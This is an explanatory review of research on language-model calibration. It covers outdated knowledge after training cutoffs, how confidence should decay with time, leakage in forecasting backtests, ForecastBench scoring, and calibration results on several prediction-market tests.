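
Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists the holders of many offices and their dates in office. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues used these records in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) to write 3,511 questions about four types of fact, including who headed a government in a given year. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They counted a question as "drifted" if the right answer was someone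 who took office after the model's cutoff.

They then compared each answer with the full list of office-holders, which allowed them to sort answers into five knowledge states. Suppose Adams held a post until 2020, Baker from 2020 to 2024 and Clark after that, and the model's cutoff is the end of 2022:

| State | Year in the question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2021 | Baker |
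| Anachronism | 2021 | Adams |
| Obsolete-current | 2025 | Baker |
| Stale recall | 2025 | Adams |
| Confabulation | 2025 | Somebody who never held the post |

A model whose knowledge stopped in 2022 would be expected to answer Baker. Adams had already left by then, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain why a model would name Adams for 2025. The model either never learned the latest information from before its cutoff or failed to use it.

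Telling these two errors apart requires the right cutoff. For Llama 3.1 8B, Elbadry and colleagues used the official cutoff of December 2023, but Pęzik and colleagues found that its scores dropped in March of that year. If someone left office in the summer of 2023, naming that person counts as stale recall even if the model's knowledge ended before they left.

A tester who builds a similar set should also ask the model who held each post at the cutoff. If the model gets that wrong, its error about the current holder comes from a gap in what it learned before the cutoff. The set also needs posts that did not change hands, just as a test of invented names needs real ones.

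### What confidence measures and internal probes detect

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether confidence could separate questions whose answers had changed from those whose answers had not, using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.52, and token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, had 0.53. Agreement in meaning among sampled answers did little better, at 0.54, because a model tends to repeat the same outdated name in every sample.

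On average, the models were less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones. Average entropy, which is higher when confidence is lower, was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. About 31% of stale recalls came with more confidence than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were the same for both. The AUROCs may be so close to chance because the models also got many unchanged posts wrong, with low confidence. Entropy was still a poor practical filter. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of stale recalls on average, with a range of 37% to 72% across models. Some of these rates rest on few cases, since Qwen 2.5 7B produced only 18 stale recalls in the whole test.

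The other approach was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Elbadry and colleagues trained one for each model on questions with known drift labels and tested it on other facts. The probes had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.95, with an average of 0.89. (The abstract gives a slightly lower range, 0.80 to 0.93.)

They also warn that such probes' scores can be inflated. Under their definition, a question about 2015 can never be drifted, so a probe can score well just by detecting the year in the question. The average AUROC was about 0.96 on questions about all years, but 0.89 on questions about years after the cutoff. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.83. The best layer for reading the signal also changed in five of the six models.

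The restriction may not remove the whole problem. The year still helps predict changes, because a post is more likely to have changed hands three years after the cutoff than one year after it. A model also cannot store a change that happened after its last training document. A probe that predicts such changes must rely on clues that a change is likely, such as the type of post or the end of a term, or on documents newer than the official cutoff.

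Elbadry and colleagues argue that a further test rules out explanations based on the question alone. They gave identical questions to two models, one with a cutoff before a change of office-holder and one with a cutoff after it. In at least 97.5% of cases, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher drift score. But they had trained each probe on labels that depended on its own model's cutoff. For a year between the two cutoffs, the training data for the earlier model's probe included drifted examples and the data for the later model's probe included none, so probes that detected only the year could produce at least part of this result.

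Whatever the probes detect has little influence on the answers. Removing the corresponding direction from Llama 2's internal activity changed none of 300 answers, and in three other models it changed fewer than 10%. A probe might still be useful for deciding when to look up an answer, even though the model's own confidence doesn't reflect the signal. The probe's score would need recalibration first, since AUROC measures only ranking.

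### Amended laws and revised medical guidelines

In law and medicine, changes are well documented and outdated answers can do harm, but the main studies measured accuracy and refusals, not confidence. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a language model draft questions about German statutes that changed after 1 November 2024, and legal experts accepted 115 of them. In one, a tenant objects by email to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter in January 2025.

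Without searching, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither gave a fully correct legal argument for any question. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so some of the right conclusions were probably lucky guesses.

Prior and colleagues write that the models "confidently applied superseded provisions", and their evidence is the small number of refusals. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, but Claude refused 22 times (19%). These numbers are hard to interpret because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient, yet this part of the test included no texts. A model that followed the instructions literally would have refused every question. Refusal counts also don't measure how confident a model was when it answered, which could have been 95% or 55%.

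For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of older and newer clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
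| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0% |

If a model picked its wrong answers at random, a third of them would be the outdated recommendation. The share was 84% for GPT-5 and 60% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5's errors therefore came mostly from outdated knowledge, and it chose "I don't know" on only one question in 40. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" far more often, but 83% of its other valid choices were right, only slightly more than GPT-4.1's 78%.

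The cutoff alone can't explain most of these errors. The newer guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, and accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer instead of dropping at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear in more training documents because authors have had longer to cite them. A model can therefore give an outdated recommendation even when its training data includes the newer one.

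### How far confidence should fall

A model can't know which ministers resigned after its training ended, but it can know how often ministers are replaced. Suppose posts of a certain kind last five years on average, and the chance that a post changes hands is the same in every month. If t is the time since the cutoff and m the average duration, then

probability of no change = exp(−t / m)

After 18 months this is exp(−1.5/5) = exp(−0.3), or about 74%. If the model was 98% sure of the office-holder at the cutoff, its confidence in the same name should now be 0.98 × 0.74, or about 73%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, always starting from 98%:

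| Average duration | 6 months after the cutoff | 18 months | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 76% | 46% | 22% |
| 5 years | 89% | 73% | 54% |
| 20 years | 96% | 91% | 84% |

A model that stayed 98% confident after 18 months would be overconfident by about 25 points on posts held for five years on average. A model that gave 73% for all of them would be calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5 on these posts, which is not a fault if it has no way to tell which ones changed. The elapsed time should also be counted from when the model's knowledge actually ends. If that was ten months before the official cutoff, as estimated for GPT-OSS 120B, the right confidence would be about 61%, not 73%.

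If the rate of change is constant, how long someone had been in office at the cutoff doesn't affect the chance that they have since left. That is a reasonable approximation for football managers, who can lose their jobs at any time, but a poor one for presidents with fixed terms. A president who was one year into a five-year term at the cutoff will very probably still be in office 18 months later, while one who was four years in will have faced an election or had to leave.

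Using one average tenure for different posts also causes errors. If people stay in half the posts for two years on average and in the other half for eight, the overall average is five years, but only 65% of the posts will have the same holder after 18 months, not the 74% implied by the five-year average.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced the task of predicting how long a fact will stay true and used the predictions to lower a model's confidence in its answers. They trained a small language model mainly on dated facts from Wikidata. For each new fact, it gave probabilities for 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. They multiplied the original confidence by the predicted probability that the fact would last at least as long as the gap between training and question. The method doesn't assume that facts change at a constant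 rate, because the small model can spread probability across the durations in any way.

One test used 322 questions with answers from both 2018 and 2021, and 157 of the answers had changed. T5, trained on the 2018 answers, scored 36% against the 2018 answers and 17% against the 2021 answers. Its answers and confidence were the same in both cases, so the fall in accuracy raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to 0.265.

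Adjusting confidence with the predicted durations brought ECE back down to 0.131, even though the predictions were off by more than eight years on average. AUROC stayed at about 0.77, so the adjustment corrected the overall level of confidence but did not make confidence better at identifying wrong answers. Setting confidence to zero for every question whose answer had changed, which requires knowing the changes, gave an ECE of 0.116. Lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount gave 0.180. For a second system, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, this uniform cut reduced ECE from 0.433 to 0.259, almost as low as the 0.235 reached with the predicted durations.

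Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their formula ignores when a fact began, so it treats a president's first and last years alike. They also note that rates of change can vary over time. The title of world's tallest building, for example, has passed to a new building more and more quickly.

Many facts can also change together. An election may replace a whole cabinet, so 20 questions about ministers in one government are closer to one independent observation than to 20. A model that gives each answer 73% confidence could be well calibrated over many governments, yet its confidence could look far too high or too low on that test. In an extreme case, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025 and changed almost every address in the country. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test from this reform and calculates its confidence intervals by treating each old province, not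 each address, as the independent unit.

### Telling a model today's date

A model needs the current date to lower its confidence according to how much time has passed since its training cutoff. There is good evidence that giving models a date changes their answers, but much less evidence about how it affects their confidence.

Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province certain addresses belong to, after a reform had changed the answer. At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When the question gave no hint, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this share to as much as 100%.

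The position of the date mattered. In a follow-up on 80 addresses that left out the province, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's question. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen planned this comparison after seeing their first results and ran each condition once, but the differences are very large.

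All of these models had learned about the reform in training, so the date helped them choose between two answers they already had. A date can't supply an answer from after the cutoff, so for those changes a model should give the old answer with less confidence. The results also show that a model can give an outdated answer even when it learned about the change in training, so a tester who estimated the cutoff from plain questions about changed facts could place it much too early.

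Work on token probabilities comes closer to measuring confidence. Phan and Nguyen report that Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared the scores four base models gave to earlier and later holders of the same post. The earlier holder scored higher in 4% to 10% of the changes of holder that the models had learned, and adding a one-line date before the question reversed the order in 61% to 81% of those cases. A date can therefore shift probability from an old name to a newer one, again among names the model has seen.

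The date in a system prompt can also make a model refuse questions whose answers don't depend on the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions of this kind, changing only the date in the system prompt. Llama 3 models lost accuracy with implausible dates such as 1941 or 3846, mostly because they refused to answer, often questioning the date. Models from other families did not lose accuracy through refusals.

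These studies leave open whether a plausible date lowers confidence by the right amount. A tester could find out by repeatedly asking a model for the probability that a named person holds a post today, giving a different current date each time. If people hold such posts for five years on average, a model's confidence should fall from 98% at the cutoff to 73% after 18 months and 36% after five years. Its confidence about people's birthplaces should stay the same. If confidence falls for both, the date is acting as a general warning, and if it falls for neither, the date is having no effect. The tester can run this check before anyone leaves these posts, because past records give the expected rate of turnover.

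## How to set up a forecasting test without hindsight

A forecasting test measures calibration only if the model has no access to the outcomes. In a live test, the tester asks about undecided events and waits for the outcomes. In a backtest, the tester asks about events that happened after the model's training cutoff and scores the forecasts immediately. Live tests are slow and usually small. Backtests are faster and can be much larger, but outcomes can leak to the model in several ways.

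### Waiting for outcomes or replaying the past

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes how the company tests the AI forecaster it sells, using both live tournaments and a backtest. The tournaments, on the forecasting site Metaculus, have a few hundred questions per season. From these, the company learns only months later whether a change to its system helped, and by then the news, the questions and the competing systems have changed too. The backtest has 1,907 questions, and each run takes hours and costs about $2,000. In the backtest, the system searches an archive of web pages frozen before the questions resolved.

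Every version of the system answers the same backtest questions, so FutureSearch can compare scores question by question. This removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. On 1,810 shared questions, a difference of 0.010 in average score had a margin of error of about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. Live tests rarely come close to this precision. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, cites a live test of another AI system, the AIA Forecaster, on 64 prediction markets. The forecaster's developers acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus.

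FutureSearch reports that backtests rank systems in much the same order as live tests. This supports using backtests to compare systems, but it is weaker evidence that they measure calibration accurately. If leaked outcomes made every system right more often, the ranking could stay the same while every system looked less overconfident than it is.

Backtests also go out of date, because newer models have seen the outcomes in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, adds that training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates. A backtest of a new model can therefore draw questions only from a short period, which rules out long-range forecasts.

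### Leakage through training and search

A stated cutoff is only approximate, so a model's training data may already include some of the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no record of a meeting, which was consistent with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023 instead, the model correctly answered 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October the press had discussed a possible November visit. Even so, a model's reply that it has no record of an event is weak evidence that the event is missing from its training data.

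Leaving out the first few months after the stated cutoff reduces the risk that the model already knows the outcomes, as it does in tests of changed facts. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend not to know the outcome.

Search is a larger source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters of two search engines on almost 400 resolved questions each. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The model's Brier score was 0.10 with documents that strongly suggested or revealed the answer and 0.24 with leak-free documents, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

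The four causes found in the audit were edits to old pages, links to newer stories beside an article, the absence of something that would be on the page if the event had happened, and wrong publication dates. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a search restricted to pages from January to September 2024 returned one dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

Even a genuinely old page can leak information about later events, because today's search engine selected it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They selected this example, and nobody has measured how much such rankings help a forecaster.

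A second filter can remove most leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), an automated reviewer found facts from after the cutoff in 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) that had passed such a filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in 1,000 of the remaining results. But a forecast may draw on dozens of results. If leaks were independent, a set of 30 results would contain at least one leak 34% of the time. The share of spoiled forecasts is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster and many leaked facts won't reveal the answer.

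Filtering can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an editor has added the outcome to an old article, the filter discards the whole article, including any earlier text that would have misled the model.

A leak can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and would get 70% right without leaks. If search reveals the answer to 41% of the questions and the model gets all of those right, its accuracy rises to 82%. It then looks overconfident by 8 percentage points instead of 20.

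### Questions that reveal their own answers

A backtest that includes only resolved questions can reveal the answer when a question's deadline is still in the future. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the question has already resolved, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. Similarly, somebody might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that receives this question in 2025 and is told it has resolved can infer that she didn't, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

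At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set from 2024 had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another set from 2025. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which either a yes or a no could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

The same problem affects a live test if the tester scores it too early. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether events will happen within a year, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each a 20% chance. After six months, ten of the events have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. All the resolved questions have the answer yes, so the forecasts look 80 points too low. The tester should wait until the deadline for all the questions has passed before scoring any of them.

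Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different weakness, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. One set generated from 2024 news asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a reader can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave it no documents. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 55% on Metaculus questions, 59% on questions from the prediction market Manifold, and the 50% expected from random guessing.

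### How the choice of questions affects calibration

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative by giving every question the base rate, which is the share of questions that resolve yes. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, and none of the others do. The better-informed forecaster therefore has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.01, compared with 0 for the first, but a better Brier score, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

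The Brier score also changes little with skill on rare events, because its uncertainty term is small for them. At a base rate of 5%, perfect forecasts score less than 0.05 per question better than always forecasting 5%, while moderate skill on questions with a 50% base rate can improve the score by 0.10.

A model that forecasts well a week ahead may not do so a year ahead. FutureSearch ran the same model through two sets of software tools and found no difference on forecasts made 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier scores were 0.154 and 0.145. An average over all questions can hide such a difference, so a tester should report calibration separately for each forecast horizon.

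Even a very large test can give misleading results if its questions share a cause, such as questions about ministers in one government. In a toy example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether all later tosses come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Before the hidden toss, the right forecast for each later toss is 50%. But about 67% or 33% of the later tosses will come up heads, so a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time will seem about 17 points off, however many tosses follow. A forecaster who always says 67% will look calibrated half the time, and will then score better than the one who says 50%.

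Running the test over several separate periods prevents any single event, such as an election, from affecting all of them.

Errors in recorded outcomes also distort measured calibration at high confidence. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for automated resolution. If 3% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, events that happen 99% of the time will appear to happen 96% of the time.

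### Why 100 questions are too few

Suppose a model gives 85% confidence to each of 100 independent forecasts. If 80 turn out right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy at that confidence level runs from 71% to 87%. If 85 turn out right, the interval runs from 77% to 91%. Both intervals include 80% and 85%, so neither result would show which of the two is the true rate.

A tester might rate a model as 85% reliable if it gets 83 or more answers right and as 80% reliable if it gets fewer. This rule would misjudge a model that is 80% reliable 27% of the time and one that is 85% reliable 24% of the time.

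| Number of forecasts | Standard error if true reliability is 80% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point |

If a model's 85% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, a tester needs about 430 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish two models whose forecasts come true 80% and 85% of the time, the tester needs about 900 forecasts from each if the models answer different questions.

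These numbers count only forecasts made at 85% confidence. If the forecasts in a 100-question test are spread over the whole scale, perhaps 15 will be near that level. The test provides even less information if some outcomes share causes. If the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same group, they provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 45, independent questions.

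### How ForecastBench asks and scores its questions

ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe later changes. A new round of 500 questions now starts every two weeks, with 250 questions of each type:

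- Dataset questions come from templates filled with data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and similar subjects. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in a given month. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give one probability for each.

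The two types overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that climate data could answer one market question, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells forecasts by people, but anyone can check the example. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) objects that some questions, such as those about chess players' ratings, have little practical relevance.

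Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = average of (entrant's squared error − question's difficulty)

For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. An adjusted score of zero therefore means the forecaster matched the market, and a negative score means it did better. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill.

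In March 2026, the leaderboard switched from Brier scores to a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The index is 100% for perfect foresight and 50% for always answering 50%. An index of 70% corresponds to a Brier score of 0.09. It doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

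Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that forecasters get the best expected score on the index by reporting their true probabilities, as with the Brier score, but they corrected this in an addendum. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 100%. This incentive nearly disappears with ten independent questions. It does not affect the ranking, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

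The index is harder to compare over time. ForecastBench adds the questions' average difficulty to the adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average changes as more questions resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, found that the market-question index for one group's July 2024 forecasts fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although neither the forecasts nor the group's adjusted score had changed.

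Early results can also be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that three of four Google DeepMind models that were above the human benchmark on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 had dropped below it by April. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its main leaderboards.

None of these scores measures calibration separately. To find out how often events forecast at 80% happen, a tester must calculate it from the individual forecasts, which ForecastBench publishes.

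### When the model has seen the market price

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. If events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, a model can look well calibrated just by repeating the price. Entrants in ForecastBench's main competition, the tournament, receive the price from the day the question set was built, usually ten days before forecasts are due.

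Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

ForecastBench also ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, the models' median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of these models' measured skill on market questions, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

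Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. It randomly resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the entry's adjusted score, then corrected for running 527 tests. As of 11 August 2026, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompts, so Dominus's description of the 442 as worse than the price they "were handed" isn't quite what the test measured. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry that copied the older price exactly could therefore count as significantly worse. Compared with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored the same or lower, but Dominus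 ran no significance test on that count. Dominus also doesn't state whether the 527 include the benchmark's own runs without a price.

The finding that none beat the market also needs to be interpreted with caution. The strongest entry, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.004, and the median of a group of expert human forecasters had 0.017. After the correction, Cassi's result would have been significant only if at least 42 other entries had produced similar evidence. Dominus argues that both uncorrected results deserve attention because other people had already singled out Cassi and the human group. This is reasonable for the human group, which had been ForecastBench's benchmark since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* singled out for its high rank on largely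 the same data.

Dominus quotes no response from the institute to these findings, but reports its explanation of the scoring rule. The institute considers the due-date price the right standard because tournament entrants can use tools. That is a fair reason to rank entrants against the newer price, but they were given an older one.

A model can score worse than the market and still be well calibrated, for instance if it gives the base rate every time. To find out whether a model's confidence comes from the market price, a tester can ask each question with and without the price. When the price is withheld, the tester must also block searches for it, since Paleka and colleagues note that models can find human forecasts online or in their training data. When the price is shown, the most informative questions are those where the model's forecast differs from it. If the model gives a probability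 of 90% on 200 questions priced at about 70%, and 140 of the events happen, the market was calibrated and the model's changes only added overconfidence.

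## How well calibrated forecasts of future events are

When language models received recent news and market prices, their forecasts were about as well calibrated as the prices. Models that saw only the question did little better than forecasting the base rate, and events they rated as nearly certain often did not happen. The best forecasting systems of 2026 are about as accurate as expert human forecasters, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether their probabilities are calibrated.

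### Forecasts made with news and market prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models and model variants on Prophet Arena, a live test that takes its questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The evaluation covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. An event can have many yes-or-no contracts, such as one for each team that might win a championship. The model gives a probability for each contract. Every model received the current market prices and the same news, which GPT-4o had collected through web searches. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolved, because those depend mostly on breaking news.

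| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Yang and colleagues highlight five models with Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22, all of which had a lower ECE than the market price. Of the other 18 models, 13 also had a lower ECE than the market and five had a higher one.

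Reliability curves plot how often events happened against the forecast probability. The curves for the best model, o3, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, were similar at intermediate probabilities. But when o3 gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, it was almost always right, while DeepSeek-R1 was right much less often. These extreme forecasts were common, so they account for much of the difference in ECE.

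Beating the market's calibration is less impressive when the prompt includes the market price. A model could start from the price and make it less extreme, which would improve calibration if prices were too close to 0 or 100%. The price of a rarely traded contract may also be out of date, so the baseline could understate how well calibrated active traders are. Betting a dollar on each contract, on the side the model considered underpriced, would have lost money, returning between 81 and 98 cents on average, depending on the model.

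The calibration figures also cover a narrow mix of questions, as sports made up 76% of the events. When Yang and colleagues gave four categories equal weight, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.128 and the market's was 0.149, but they did not repeat the calibration analysis with those weights. The Brier scores give every event equal weight, while the formula for ECE gives every contract equal weight. Events had about 53 contracts on average, so those with many contracts may dominate the ECE figures.

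### Forecasts made from the question alone

KalshiBench, Nel's test of 300 Kalshi questions, gave models the question and the rules for resolving it, but no news or prices. The questions closed in October and November 2025, and 40% resolved yes. Always forecasting that base rate would score 0.241. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one of the five models to do better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and an ECE of 0.120. Combining Nel's ten confidence groups into five gives its reliability curve:

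| Claude's forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Of the 20 events to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, 14 happened. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 48% to 85%, well below Claude's average forecast of 95% for those events. Chance inflates the overall ECE, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average.

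The other four models had ECEs between 0.284 and 0.395, but these figures are unreliable. GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer when the prompt asked for the probability of "yes" (first section). Nel's counts suggest that three other models often did the same. A model that followed the instructions would give a probability below 50% about as often as it answered "no".

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
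|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | +9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | +12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | +14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | +16.0 points |

The last column avoids most of this problem because it counts both 10% and 90% as 90% confidence in the model's answer. All five models were still overconfident, but by 5 to 16 points. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based partly on GPT-5.2 having the highest ECE. In the last column, GPT-5.2 is close to Kimi-K2 and slightly better than Qwen3-235B, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

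Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions sampled from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest after June 2025. On the newer half, always forecasting the base rate would score 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the smaller scored 0.234, significantly worse.

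Li and colleagues do not report ECE, but they split the Brier score of a Claude Opus model into its three parts:

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer questions, the model was worse at separating events that would happen from events that would not, but its calibration did not get worse and may even have improved, though the intervals for the two calibration terms overlap. We would expect this if the model had less relevant information and lowered its confidence to match. Its calibration was still far from perfect, since a term of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency.

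The two halves do not fully separate outcomes the models could have seen in training from those they could not. Li and colleagues call the newer half "post-cutoff", but three of the four Claude models have listed cutoffs after June 2025. This hardly matters for Opus 4.6, since only 51 of its 1,501 newer questions resolved before its cutoff, but 42% of Sonnet 4.6's did. Still, Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5, which has an earlier cutoff, and all six models had worse Brier scores on the older half. The models therefore seem to have memorized few of the outcomes, even for events that happened before training ended.

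### Why the calibration results differ

The tests gave their models very different information:

| Test | What the model saw | Best Brier score | Score to beat | ECE of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | News and market prices | 0.184 | 0.187 (market price) | 0.042 |
| KalshiBench | Question and resolution rules | 0.227 | 0.241 (base rate) | 0.120 |
| Polymarket test | Question only | 0.183 | 0.216 (base rate) | Not reported |

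The Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.183 are not comparable because they come from different questions. A model could score 0.187 on Prophet Arena by repeating the market price as its forecast. The models had no price to repeat on the Polymarket questions, and using their own knowledge improved their Brier scores by at most 0.033 over forecasting the base rate.

Yang and colleagues used 100 of their events to test directly how information affects forecasts. Average Brier scores were best when models had both news and prices, slightly worse with prices alone, and worst with neither. Information is therefore a likely reason for the low ECEs on Prophet Arena, but they give no calibration results for this comparison, so they haven't shown how much of the difference it explains.

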